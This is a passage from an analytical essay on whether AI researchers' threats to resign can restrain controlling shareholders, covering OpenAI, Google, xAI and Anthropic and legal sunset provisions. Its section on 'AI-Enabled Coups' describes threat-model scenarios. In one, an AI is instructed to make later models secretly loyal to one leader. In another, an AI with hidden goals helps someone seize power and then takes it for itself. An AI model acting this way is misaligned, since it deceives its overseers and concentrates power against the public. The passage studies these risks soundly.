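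The protesters won a company policy, which management could change without asking them. On 4 February 2025, less than seven years later, Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a post that democracies should lead AI development and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on national security. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the post did not mention the old promises. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wanted an "ironclad" agreement from Musk to avoid depending on this kind of promise.

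On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies that had agreed to provide AI for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had tried to stop the deal from inside the company. He took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, but that it then quietly signed.

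Most of the resignations came after that. In June a Google director left over the Pentagon contracts, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned over military work Google was already doing, not over fears of a future AI catastrophe (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were preparing to (EconoTimes and Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). Google was still taking part in the agreements in late October.

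These protesters were in a weaker position than those of 2018. Google had already signed, so it would have had to abandon an agreement instead of letting one expire. People were also leaving one at a time over several months. Seven other companies had made similar agreements, so an AI researcher who objected to military work had fewer places to go, and Google could expect the Pentagon to get its AI from a competitor if Google withdrew.

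### Researchers who left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues in December 2020 to found Anthropic. They did not make their departure conditional on any concession from OpenAI. In Hirschman's terms, they chose exit over voice, and OpenAI lost people who might have argued with its leaders for years. Some of those most likely to support the directors against Altman in 2023 may already have left by then.

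A second group left in 2024, including Sutskever and Jan Leike, who both resigned in May. They had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to keep extremely powerful AI safe and under human control. Sutskever testified that the team was doing "the most important work for the long term", and OpenAI disbanded it shortly after he left. Leike joined Anthropic in May. By founding it, the first group had given safety researchers another place to work.

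Several other senior safety researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, left around the same time, many with public warnings about the company. OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements is the clearest concession anyone won by leaving that year. But it concerned the terms of leaving, and the safety researchers had mainly wanted the company to change its priorities.

Rosie Campbell left OpenAI only after it told her, in late 2024, that it was dissolving her team, AGI Readiness. The team studied the risks of AGI and was particularly concerned about a few companies gaining too much power through it. (According to The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony, the Superalignment team was to be dissolved at the same time as AGI Readiness, but Sutskever, who had led Superalignment, remembered it ending months earlier.) Members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none that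 would let her continue the work, so she left. Threatening to resign would not have helped her, because OpenAI had already decided it could do without the work.

The November 2023 letter had needed the whole company, including people who sold ChatGPT subscriptions and ran its servers. The safety researchers were a small group whose work did not bring in revenue. If they left, the company could still release its next product on time, possibly with fewer objections. Their departures are a fairly good example of a loss that does the leader little harm, even if it greatly harms everyone else.

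### xAI's co-founders

Musk recruited eleven co-founders to xAI in 2023, including senior researchers from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 28 March 2026 all of them had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

They left for different reasons over almost two years. Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI in 2024. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm, and Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February. Eight days later Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced he was leaving, and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day, reportedly amid tension over demands to improve the models. Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen were the last to leave, in March.

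The Next Web blamed Musk's management style for the departures and said it suited rockets and cars better than research. It also gave a simpler explanation, that rivals were offering enormous sums. Meta had reportedly offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years. On 13 March, Musk said that xAI was "not built right the first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. His statement could mean the co-founders were right to leave, or that he was content to replace them.

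This makes xAI an imperfect test of whether departures restrain a controlling shareholder. The co-founders made no joint demand in public, so Musk never had to choose between keeping them and doing something they opposed. If all eleven had threatened to leave together in 2024, when xAI was small and had little to offer investors besides its co-founders, he might have conceded a lot.

The case shows that a controlling shareholder can lose every co-founder and keep all of his power, because votes belong to shares and the departures did not transfer any. Eleven weeks after the last co-founder left, SpaceX sold shares to the public on terms that left Musk with more than four-fifths of the votes. Losing the researchers probably hurt xAI. Musk admitted in March that its coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. But he had already seen a larger loss at Twitter, which kept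 running after shedding roughly 80% of its workforce within months of his buying it in 2022. An owner with that experience is likely to expect little harm from resignations.

### New rivals

People who leave one AI company often start another. Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever), Thinking Machines Lab (Murati) and xAI (Musk). Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter in which OpenAI staff threatened to resign, and they left within a year of signing it.

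During the 2023 crisis, observers disagreed about what would happen if OpenAI's staff scattered. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, thought that splitting up a talented group would slow innovation. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya expected it to increase competition. Both are plausible. Research on inventors gives some support to Schloetzer, since inventors who lose their closest collaborators produce less for years. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group and kept many of their collaborators, so OpenAI bore more of that loss than they did.

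There is some evidence that competition from Anthropic made OpenAI hurry. According to Platformer, The Atlantic reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 partly because it feared that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. OpenAI would surely have released one eventually, so the launch may have come only months earlier than it otherwise would have. Still, it set off a race among much larger companies, and the directors who learned of it from Twitter had no chance to object. The departure of Anthropic's founders, some of whom may have left because they wanted more caution, may therefore have made OpenAI less cautious.

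New companies spread power, because no single owner controls all of the most advanced AI when there are several strong laboratories. Brockman and Sutskever feared that kind of control in 2017. Each laboratory also gives staff elsewhere another possible employer, which makes their threats to leave more credible. Neither effect limits what an owner can do inside a company, and the founder of a new company may take more control than anyone had at the old one. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after his co-founders refused to give him a majority, and he had a majority at xAI.

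## Why leaving loses force as a company becomes central

In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that a company on track to AGI would be much more important than any individual. No such company existed then, but there are now several candidates. One of them, Anthropic, had to publish detailed accounts before it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and AI companies have also disclosed a good deal about how much of their research AI now does. These disclosures are enough to test the claim, at least roughly.

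They were describing what could be called a strategically central company, one whose models, computing power or state ties matter so much that it keeps its power when particular people leave. Spelled out, their reasoning was:

1. As the company succeeds, more of its value lies in things that stay when people go.
2. The company can replace the people who leave.
3. The threat to leave therefore no longer outweighs what the leader gains from a disputed decision.

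The third step doesn't follow from the first two alone, because it also depends on how much the leader stands to gain. The argument is also incomplete because a company can matter more than any individual and still be unable to survive losing most of its staff at once, a prospect OpenAI's directors faced in November 2023.

### When the stakes grow faster than the loss

In the earlier model, a leader gives way when pL is greater than B, where p is the chance that staff leave, L is the leader's loss if they do, and B is the gain from the decision. Suppose the company has become central, so that B has risen from 15 to 150 and L has fallen from 40 to 30, while p is still 0.5. The expected loss is 15, a tenth of the gain, so the leader proceeds. Even if the staff were certain to leave, the leader would lose only 30, which is still less than the gain.

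L fell in that example, but the threat can fail even when L rises.

| Company | B | L | p | Expected loss | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | Gives way |
| Central, with staff who are easy to replace | 150 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | Proceeds |
| Central, with staff who are hard to replace | 150 | 120 | 0.5 | 60 | Proceeds |

In the last row, a mass departure costs three times as much as it did at the small company. But the gain from the decision is ten times as large, so L is only 0.8 times B, down from 2.7 times. Whenever B is larger than L, even a fully credible threat to leave won't work.

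B also varies between decisions. The leader in the last row would still give way over a reorganisation worth 15. Staff at a central company may therefore keep winning ordinary disputes for years, but lose the first one about who controls its most powerful models.

### Computing power and capital

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's analyst profile, *Anthropic*. Sutskever thought in 2017 that roughly this amount would buy all the hardware needed for AGI. Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the same quarter, according to Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026), so the company spent nearly six times as much on computing as on staff.

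Anthropic's computing bill rose to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its October filing listed seven contracts to buy more computing, worth $630 billion, and 70% of that amount is non-cancellable, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). An amendment a week later put all its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, about half of it due before 2031. That sum would pay Anthropic's staff at the third-quarter rate for more than 130 years. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

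The contracts belong to Anthropic, so researchers who resign can't take the computing with them. Anthropic's founders needed much less when they left OpenAI. They raised $124 million in May 2021, which would now pay for about 28 hours of Anthropic's computing. Investors in 2021 had little to judge except the founders. By 2026 they could look at $17 billion of quarterly revenue. That year, in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion by selling new shares.

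This is good evidence for the first premise, but staff who account for a small share of costs can still have leverage. Pilots can ground an airline by striking, even if it spends far more on aircraft and fuel than on them.

The commitments may even make a mass departure more harmful. Usage charges, which customers can stop paying at any time, bring in 79% of Anthropic's revenue. If resignations made customers doubt its next model and it lost a fifth of its revenue, about $3.4 billion a quarter, it would still owe most of its computing bill. Its margins are thin enough for such a loss to matter. Expensive short-term computing helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Still, Anthropic could survive a few bad months, because at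 the end of September it had about $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit, roughly twice what its contracts required over the next year.

Some of the leverage that staff lose passes to suppliers. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX and expects the payments to reach $3.1 billion a month, more than five times its current spending on staff. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. As SpaceX's controlling shareholder, Musk may therefore be able to threaten to leave Anthropic more effectively than nearly anyone who works there. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have leverage, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through their cloud marketplaces. These companies can restrain Anthropic's leaders, but they all compete with Anthropic and will act for their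 own reasons.

### Models and recorded know-how

When the people who built a model leave, the company keeps the model, the code, the training data and the records of failed experiments. Their replacements used to need months to learn how everything worked. Now they can ask many of their questions to an AI model that has read all the code and wrote much of it.

But models go out of date quickly. Sacra describes customers moving their work between Anthropic and OpenAI as new releases change which company has the better model. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, attributed much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals'. If a few months of weaker models can slow growth in this way, staff departures that delayed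 the next model by half a year could do much more damage.

The assets that departing staff leave behind remain very valuable for some months, after which the company needs a new model. Whether leaving is still an effective check depends on whether other staff or AI systems can build that model.

### AI that does the staff's work

Companies with enough money can usually replace staff who leave. Musk, for example, began rebuilding xAI after all his co-founders had left. Companies can now also use AI to do part of a researcher's work.

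Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed account of how far this has gone. In May 2026, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems, up from a few percent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't always better code, but its research staff estimated in March that they were producing about four times as much as they would without AI.

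Other companies report similar changes. AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher's AI tools produced more than 50 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025. They measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, so the figure is a better measure of how heavily researchers used the tools than of the work's value.

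Research is harder to replace than coding, because someone has to decide what to investigate. Anthropic tested several parts of the job:

- **Running a set experiment.** Claude had to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. By April 2026 Claude was making it about 52 times faster.
- **Designing experiments.** Several copies of Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The AI agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized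 models.
- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would have done. Its best model in November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

People were still clearly better than AI models at deciding which problems mattered and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic has released stronger models since then and intends to close the gap. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic's plan depends on AI that improves itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company with that plan is trying to reduce its need for researchers, whether or not anyone there wants to weaken their bargaining power.

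AI tools can also strengthen that bargaining power. In the earlier example, a company earned 80 with two researchers, 60 with one and nothing with none, and each researcher got 16.7. Suppose AI doubles what the researchers produce, so the company earns 160 with two and 120 with one. Each researcher's pay also doubles, to 33.3, because the company still earns nothing without researchers.

Now suppose AI can run the laboratory alone, though less well. The company earns 160 with two researchers, 150 with one and 120 with none. A single researcher would add 30 and get half of that, leaving the company with 135. With two researchers each paid w, the company keeps 160 − 2w, which is 25 − 2w more than it would keep if one left. Each researcher's pay equals that gain, because the two sides split the benefit equally, so w is about 8.3. The company earns twice as much as it did before AI and pays each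 researcher half as much.

AI companies in 2026 look more like the first case, since researchers' pay has risen along with their output. The change to the second case could be quite sudden, because researchers may be extremely well paid for doing the last tenth of the work until AI can do that too.

Outside the leading AI companies, people still limit how fast work gets done. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output or employment. When firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. This makes people who can judge AI's work more valuable to those firms. Anthropic has started to automate this job too. A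 Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

Anthropic also expects that companies of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or more. Each of the 100 might then have considerable power, because losing even a few would hurt the company. But the leader would choose them, and could pay each a hundred times as much out of the same budget.

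Staff who work mostly with AI may also find it harder to act together. One Anthropic employee described how colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, each of which created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and creates no such debt. Researchers who no longer need each other's help have fewer chances to discover that they share an objection.

### Workers who can't refuse

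In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take the argument about replacement to its extreme. They worry mainly about someone seizing power over a country, but they count the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to do it.

Even dictators need other people. They need soldiers to obey, officials to administer and everyone else to keep working, and any of these groups can refuse. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of the people who refuse. A leader has to earn and keep a person's loyalty, but might be able to have an AI system trained to be loyal from the start. Once in power, such a leader could replace even the allies who had helped.

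In one of the scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but management persuades the company that this would harm productivity. The system will therefore comply if the leader later tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to one person, and no engineer will be there to refuse or warn anyone. L is close to zero because the leader doesn't need the staff, and p is close to zero because the staff don't know about the instruction.

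The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, which was far beyond what existed in April 2025. A coup that relies on loyal AI workers also requires governments or armed forces to have put such systems to work. *AI-Enabled Coups* doesn't assume that one company is far ahead, though that would increase the danger. Nor does it assume that AI will be loyal to leaders by default. It predicts strong pressure to make AI follow the law, but warns that leaders may push for AI that is loyal to them instead.

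A controlling shareholder needs much less from AI than someone planning a coup, who has to overcome an army and a legal system. The shareholder already has the legal right to run the company and only needs it to keep working after people leave. AI that replaced half of the researchers' work could be enough.

Leaving might lose its force even if AI could cover for less than half the staff. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that coups succeed when soldiers come to believe that everyone else is going along with them. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can be enough if the rest don't know how many of their comrades object. The ten researchers deciding whether to sign a letter faced the same uncertainty. If AI could cover for some of the staff, the others might conclude that the company would survive without them, and stay.

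One of several reasonable objections is that people have to build the loyal AI, and until it works, they can refuse, resign or tell others. This is a real safeguard, but only if they recognise when they are about to take the step that would end their leverage. In the scenario above, the engineers lost an argument about productivity, which few people would see as a reason to resign.

Another objection is that the AI might not be loyal, and an owner who got rid of the researchers would lose the people best able to check. *AI-Enabled Coups* accepts that an AI system with hidden goals might help someone take power and then seize it from them. This risk should lead a sensible owner to keep some experts, but it won't deter an owner who wrongly trusts the AI from removing them.

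AI could also restrain a controlling shareholder if developers trained it to refuse illegal orders, as the report recommends. Unlike employees, it would have no shares or future job to lose by refusing. But an AI that refused only illegal orders would still help with most of what a controlling shareholder might do against the wishes of staff, because most of it is legal, including replacing the directors, closing a safety team or keeping the best model for a few people.

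### Wealth, the state and reasons to stay

Staff may also become less willing to leave, which lowers p. Anthropic's employees reportedly held $232 billion of its shares when it listed (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, although early employees probably have far more and recent ones far less.

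People with that much money can afford to resign, and some will. Threatening to leave as a group is harder, because the threat works only if a mass departure would seriously damage the company, and that damage would reduce the value of their own shares. Someone with $40 million of vested shares would lose $10 million if the price fell by a quarter. A rival might compensate them for unvested shares but has little reason to cover that loss. Staff would avoid the loss if they could sell their shares before making the threat. In February 2026, a share sale worth between $5 billion and $6 billion let current and former Anthropic employees sell some of theirs.

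At OpenAI in 2023, the same incentive led staff to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, because his return would rescue the share sale. Staff whose wealth depends on the share price have a reason to act against anyone who endangers it, but little reason to act against a controlling shareholder whose plans would raise it.

A government that depends on a company's models for defence or intelligence needs them to keep working, and may care less about who runs the company. It could respond to a mass resignation by placing larger orders, lending the company its own experts or treating the walkout as a threat to national security. Secrecy also weakens staff's position, since people on classified projects can't tell most of their colleagues what they object to. But those people take longer to replace because their successors need security clearances, and a government that depends on a company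 has good reason to watch its owner closely.

So far the evidence of dependence is mixed. Google kept its Pentagon contracts when staff resigned over them, but too few resigned to show what Google or the Pentagon would do in a real emergency. The Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, so it could probably have done without any one of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments keep buying military AI from several suppliers so that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. The government would find this harder if one company's models became much better than the others'.

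Finally, people may stay because they think the decisive moment is close. A researcher who expects AGI in ten years can resign, work elsewhere and perhaps return, but one who expects it next year would give up the chance to influence it. Suppose she thinks she has a 2% chance of changing how the company uses AGI if she stays, and a 1% chance if she leaves and speaks out. She will stay even if she detests the current leadership, and a leader who knows how she thinks has little to fear from her. If many researchers think this way, p falls as AGI approaches, while B rises.

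This belief is also convenient for someone with $40 million of shares. It may still be right, but researchers who believe it could decide in advance what would make them leave, while they have nothing to lose by deciding.

### Evidence that people still matter

If AI companies could easily replace their researchers, they wouldn't pay them so much. Anthropic's staff, including those who do no research, cost an average of $106,920 a month each in the third quarter, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Kabir also mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion but left after a year. Meta evidently thought one person could be worth that much.

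Such pay is strong evidence against the second premise, at least for now, but much weaker evidence that researchers can restrain an owner. Staff costs were only about 10% of Anthropic's revenue, so its leaders could have doubled everyone's pay for an extra $1.7 billion a quarter instead of giving in to their demands.

People who leave can still raise enormous sums, and Anthropic is the best example. Its founders left OpenAI in December 2020, and by May 2026 it could raise $65 billion in a single round, at a valuation of $965 billion. No leader of an AI company can now assume that a group of departing researchers will remain small. But Anthropic took more than five years to reach that scale, and it began when a company could start with $124 million. A group that left in 2026 would need far more money, and sooner, to compete at the same level.

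Staff who leave might not have to start from nothing, though. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, and the coding company Cursor built one of its models on one from Moonshot, according to Sacra. Rivals may also be using a company's products to copy its models. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue comes from customers who break its rules, and Fried reports that some experts think much of this is distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Trained models stay behind when staff leave, but they are less exclusive than the first premise suggests.

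Researchers who leave also take their ideas and their knowledge of which approaches are promising. How much this matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, a company with more computing power and better AI can usually outpace the people who left, though it may not if one of them has the next important idea.

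Customers and regulators also pay attention to who leaves. The researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 had little effect on its products, but publicity about the company's exit terms made it drop those terms within a week. A mass resignation by the people who test a company's models for safety would be more alarming, since outsiders can't easily do the tests themselves. Large customers might move to a rival, and regulators might delay a release. A threat to resign could work even if AI did most of the testing, because it would depend on outsiders trusting the departing staff more than the company or its AI.

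### Signs that leverage is falling

As of 2026, the first premise looks largely right and the second only partly right. Leading researchers are still hard to replace, though AI does a growing share of their work. The conclusion may already hold for the largest decisions, because it requires only that B grow faster than L. Several observations would show whether staff are losing leverage more generally.

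Pay is one of the easiest indicators to follow of how much AI companies need their researchers. If revenue keeps rising while companies stop making large counter-offers to researchers who have offers elsewhere, the companies probably expect to manage without them. The ratio of computing costs to staff costs is less useful, because a chip shortage alone can raise it.

Delays after departures would be better evidence. When a senior team leaves, outsiders can see whether the company's next model is late or compares worse with rivals' models. If teams of similar importance leave in 2027 and 2029 and only the first departure causes a delay, L has fallen. Companies could also disclose how often AI chooses which experiments to run, and whether the results are worse when no person checks the choice.

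Since SpaceX and Anthropic listed in 2026, anyone has been able to see how far their share prices move when important researchers resign unexpectedly. A 3% fall at a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $45 billion. Investors may be reacting to what a departure reveals about the company's problems as well as to losing the researcher, so a single fall proves little. A long run of senior departures with no price reaction would be stronger evidence that leaving has lost force.

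The clearest evidence would come from another confrontation like the one in November 2023, in which staff made a joint demand, had other jobs to go to and plainly meant to leave. If a controlling shareholder refused, lost most of the researchers and still released a leading model the next year, other owners would have much less reason to give in to staff demands.

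## Control that ends after a set time or event

Staff who might lose their leverage just when they need it can use it earlier to get a limit on the controller's power. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wanted a limit that would distribute power over the company after two to three years, whatever happened to them. The usual legal tool is a sunset provision, which the pension funds also asked SpaceX to adopt.

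### How a sunset works

Most sunsets convert each ten-vote share into a one-vote share when the trigger occurs, and its owner keeps the same fraction of the company. If a founder holds a fifth of the shares, all with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each, the founder's portion of the votes falls from 71% to 20%.

When a sunset converts an owner's shares to one vote each, the owner keeps a share of the votes equal to their share of the equity. Musk wanted 50 to 60% of OpenAI's equity, so he would have had a majority even with one vote per share. SpaceX has no sunset. If it had one, Musk would still outvote all the other shareholders after conversion whenever three in ten of their shares went unvoted. That calculation uses 42.5%, the lower estimate of his stake in Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control* (2026). A rule can restrain an owner with a stake this large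 only by capping the owner's votes or board seats directly.

The simplest trigger is a date. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) lists periods ranging from three years after listing at the payments company EVO to twenty years at the software company Workday. Workday's two founders were 46 and 71 when it listed, so they will be 66 and 91 when their extra votes end.

Other sunsets depend on the founder's stake. The review site Yelp had a seven-year limit, but its ten-vote shares converted in 2016, after about four years, because they had fallen below 10% of all its shares. A sunset can also take effect when the founder sells the shares, leaves, becomes incapacitated or dies. Anthropic has a trigger tied to its founders' departure. Without such a trigger, a founder can keep control after losing the ability to use it. Fisch and Solomon give the example of Sumner Redstone, who at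 95 and in declining health still controlled the broadcaster CBS.

### Where the rule is written

A company can put a sunset in its charter, or the controlling shareholder can promise it in a private agreement with other shareholders.

| | Charter provision | Private agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Everyone who holds the shares, including later buyers | The signatories, and usually later holders only if they sign too |
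| Who can change it | The board and shareholders, by whatever votes the law and the charter require | The signatories, often without telling anyone else |
| Who can enforce it | Shareholders generally, though the shares can convert automatically | The signatories and anyone else the agreement gives that right, usually by suing |

A controlling shareholder may have enough votes to rewrite the charter, so a charter provision that ends their control is weak unless changing it requires a separate vote of the other shareholders. If the provision is in a contract instead, the controlling shareholder can't change it without the other side's consent. The Council of Institutional Investors has proposed that any extension of control should last no more than seven years and need a majority of each class of shares, voting separately.

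A private agreement is weak in a different way, because the controller may be able to buy the signatories' consent. If Musk had signed one with his three co-founders, the four of them could have cancelled it together. If the three had left and sold their shares, there might have been nobody left with a reason to enforce it. The OpenAI nonprofit could also have signed, and it would have outlasted them, but Musk co-chaired its board. A guarantee that held "regardless" of the founders' fates would have been safer in the charter, with any change requiring a separate vote of everyone except Musk.

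### How The Trade Desk postponed its sunset

Shareholders can vote to change an end date in a company's charter. In December 2020, shareholders of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, approved changes that extended its dual-class structure and set 22 December 2025 as its final date. The changes needed two-thirds of all votes, and the company also required a majority vote of the ordinary Class A holders (The Trade Desk, 2020).

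Some shareholders sued in Delaware, where the company was incorporated. Delaware courts usually ask whether such a deal is fair to the other shareholders, because the controller gains something they don't. But they defer to the company if an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders were free to refuse and approved it. The court found in July 2022 that the company had met this standard, according to Berger, Fisch and Solomon (2023), in *Extending Dual Class Stock*. (Berger's law firm had represented the founder, Jeff Green.)

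The company then decided to move its incorporation to Nevada. Its charter required a two-thirds vote to change certain provisions, but Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules No Supermajority for Nevada Reincorporation* (2024) reports that the court held the move did not need one. Green held 49% of the votes, so he needed only about one in fifty of the other votes for a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would have required about a third of them. The Trade Desk (2024) announced that shareholders had approved the move on 14 November.

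In September 2025, three months before the sunset, the company asked shareholders to postpone it to 22 December 2035. It told them that the structure was "more important than ever" because the advertising industry was at a critical point, according to Manifest's *DCSS US The Trade Desk*. Green owned almost 98% of the high-vote shares, and the extension passed. Nasdaq decided that the extension broke its rule on voting rights and sent the company a letter of reprimand, but let it keep the extension. Another company, Seer, dropped its proposed extension.

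*Bye Bye 80s* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), which describes both cases, defends extensions by arguing that they take no voting power away from shareholders. Shareholders do keep the votes they had on the day of the extension, but anyone who bought shares expecting equal votes at the end of 2025 now has to wait until the end of 2035. A founder who can win the vote on extending a sunset can therefore keep control past its original date.

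### The arithmetic of Musk's board plan

In an email of 13 September 2017, Musk proposed to end his control by adding directors, but he set no date for this and did not propose converting any shares. He would appoint four directors and the common shareholders would elect three, initially Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. With four of the seven votes, Musk's side could have won any ordinary board decision.

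New investors and independent directors would then have diluted his four seats. Adding or removing any of these directors required all but one of the existing directors to agree.

| Directors on the board | Musk's four seats as a share | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 |
| 9 | 44% | 8 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 |

Musk's prediction that his control would change quickly was reasonable if the board grew at all. One new director who didn't vote with him would have ended his majority. With eight directors, his four could still have blocked a decision, since a tie presumably meant no action, but they couldn't have passed one.

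However, adding that new member would have required six of the seven votes. Even if all three co-founders agreed, they would have needed three of Musk's four directors. Any two of his directors could have kept the board at seven, and so preserved his majority, indefinitely.

The same rule would have stopped Musk from packing the board. To add a fifth loyal director, he would have needed two of the co-founders' votes as well as his own four, so any two co-founders could have blocked him. If the removal rule also covered the co-founders' seats, two of them could have prevented him from removing the third. The rule applied equally to both sides, but if they disagreed about every candidate, the board would have stayed as it was, with Musk in control.

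OpenAI's need for billions of dollars would have put some pressure on Musk to let the board grow, because he expected each new lead investor to get a seat. He might eventually have had to choose between keeping his majority and accepting an investor's money. But he could have postponed that choice by putting in more of his own money, or by finding investors who would vote with him.

The co-founders' protection also depended on their staying. Musk wrote that their three seats would "de facto be yours" unless they chose to step away or lost the confidence of a huge percentage of the common shareholders. If two of them had left, their successors might have agreed to add directors loyal to Musk.

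The guarantee that Brockman and Sutskever wanted would have taken effect without anyone's agreement at the time. It was unfinished, because Zilis's notes don't describe how the company would distribute power. One clause could have settled this, for example by transferring two of Musk's four seats to independent directors if the board still had fewer than twelve members on the third anniversary. He would then have had two of seven votes, so he could not have kept his majority by refusing to let the board grow.

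### Evidence that founder control loses its value

The main argument for sunsets comes from Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel's *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder's control may be worth having when a company first lists. But they argue that the benefits shrink as the founder's vision is fulfilled or goes out of date, and that the costs grow as the founder sells shares and has less money at stake in the company.

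They also explain why founders seldom give up control voluntarily. Suppose that moving to one vote per share would raise the company's value by 100, but the founder would lose other benefits of control worth 15. A founder with 20% of the shares would gain 20 from the higher value and should agree to the change. If the founder has sold down to 10%, the gain is only 10, so the founder refuses. Founders therefore have less reason to agree as they sell shares, even though unequal voting rights are then likely to do more harm.

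Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, tested the idea in 2018. His team studied 157 dual-class companies that had listed over about 15 years, 71 with sunsets and 86 without. Seven or more years after listing, those without sunsets traded at a significant discount to the others, according to IR Impact's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018). Jim Hamilton's blog (2018) says the gap opened at year seven, while Fisch and Solomon say year two. Jackson called the analysis preliminary, and it can't show that the sunsets caused the difference, because founders who agree to a sunset may run their companies differently anyway.

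In a larger study, *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) compared dual-class companies with companies that had one vote per share. They examined 8,277 American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, of which 695 had dual-class shares. They matched 563 of the 695 with a single-class company of similar size and profitability that was in the same industry and had listed within two years of it.

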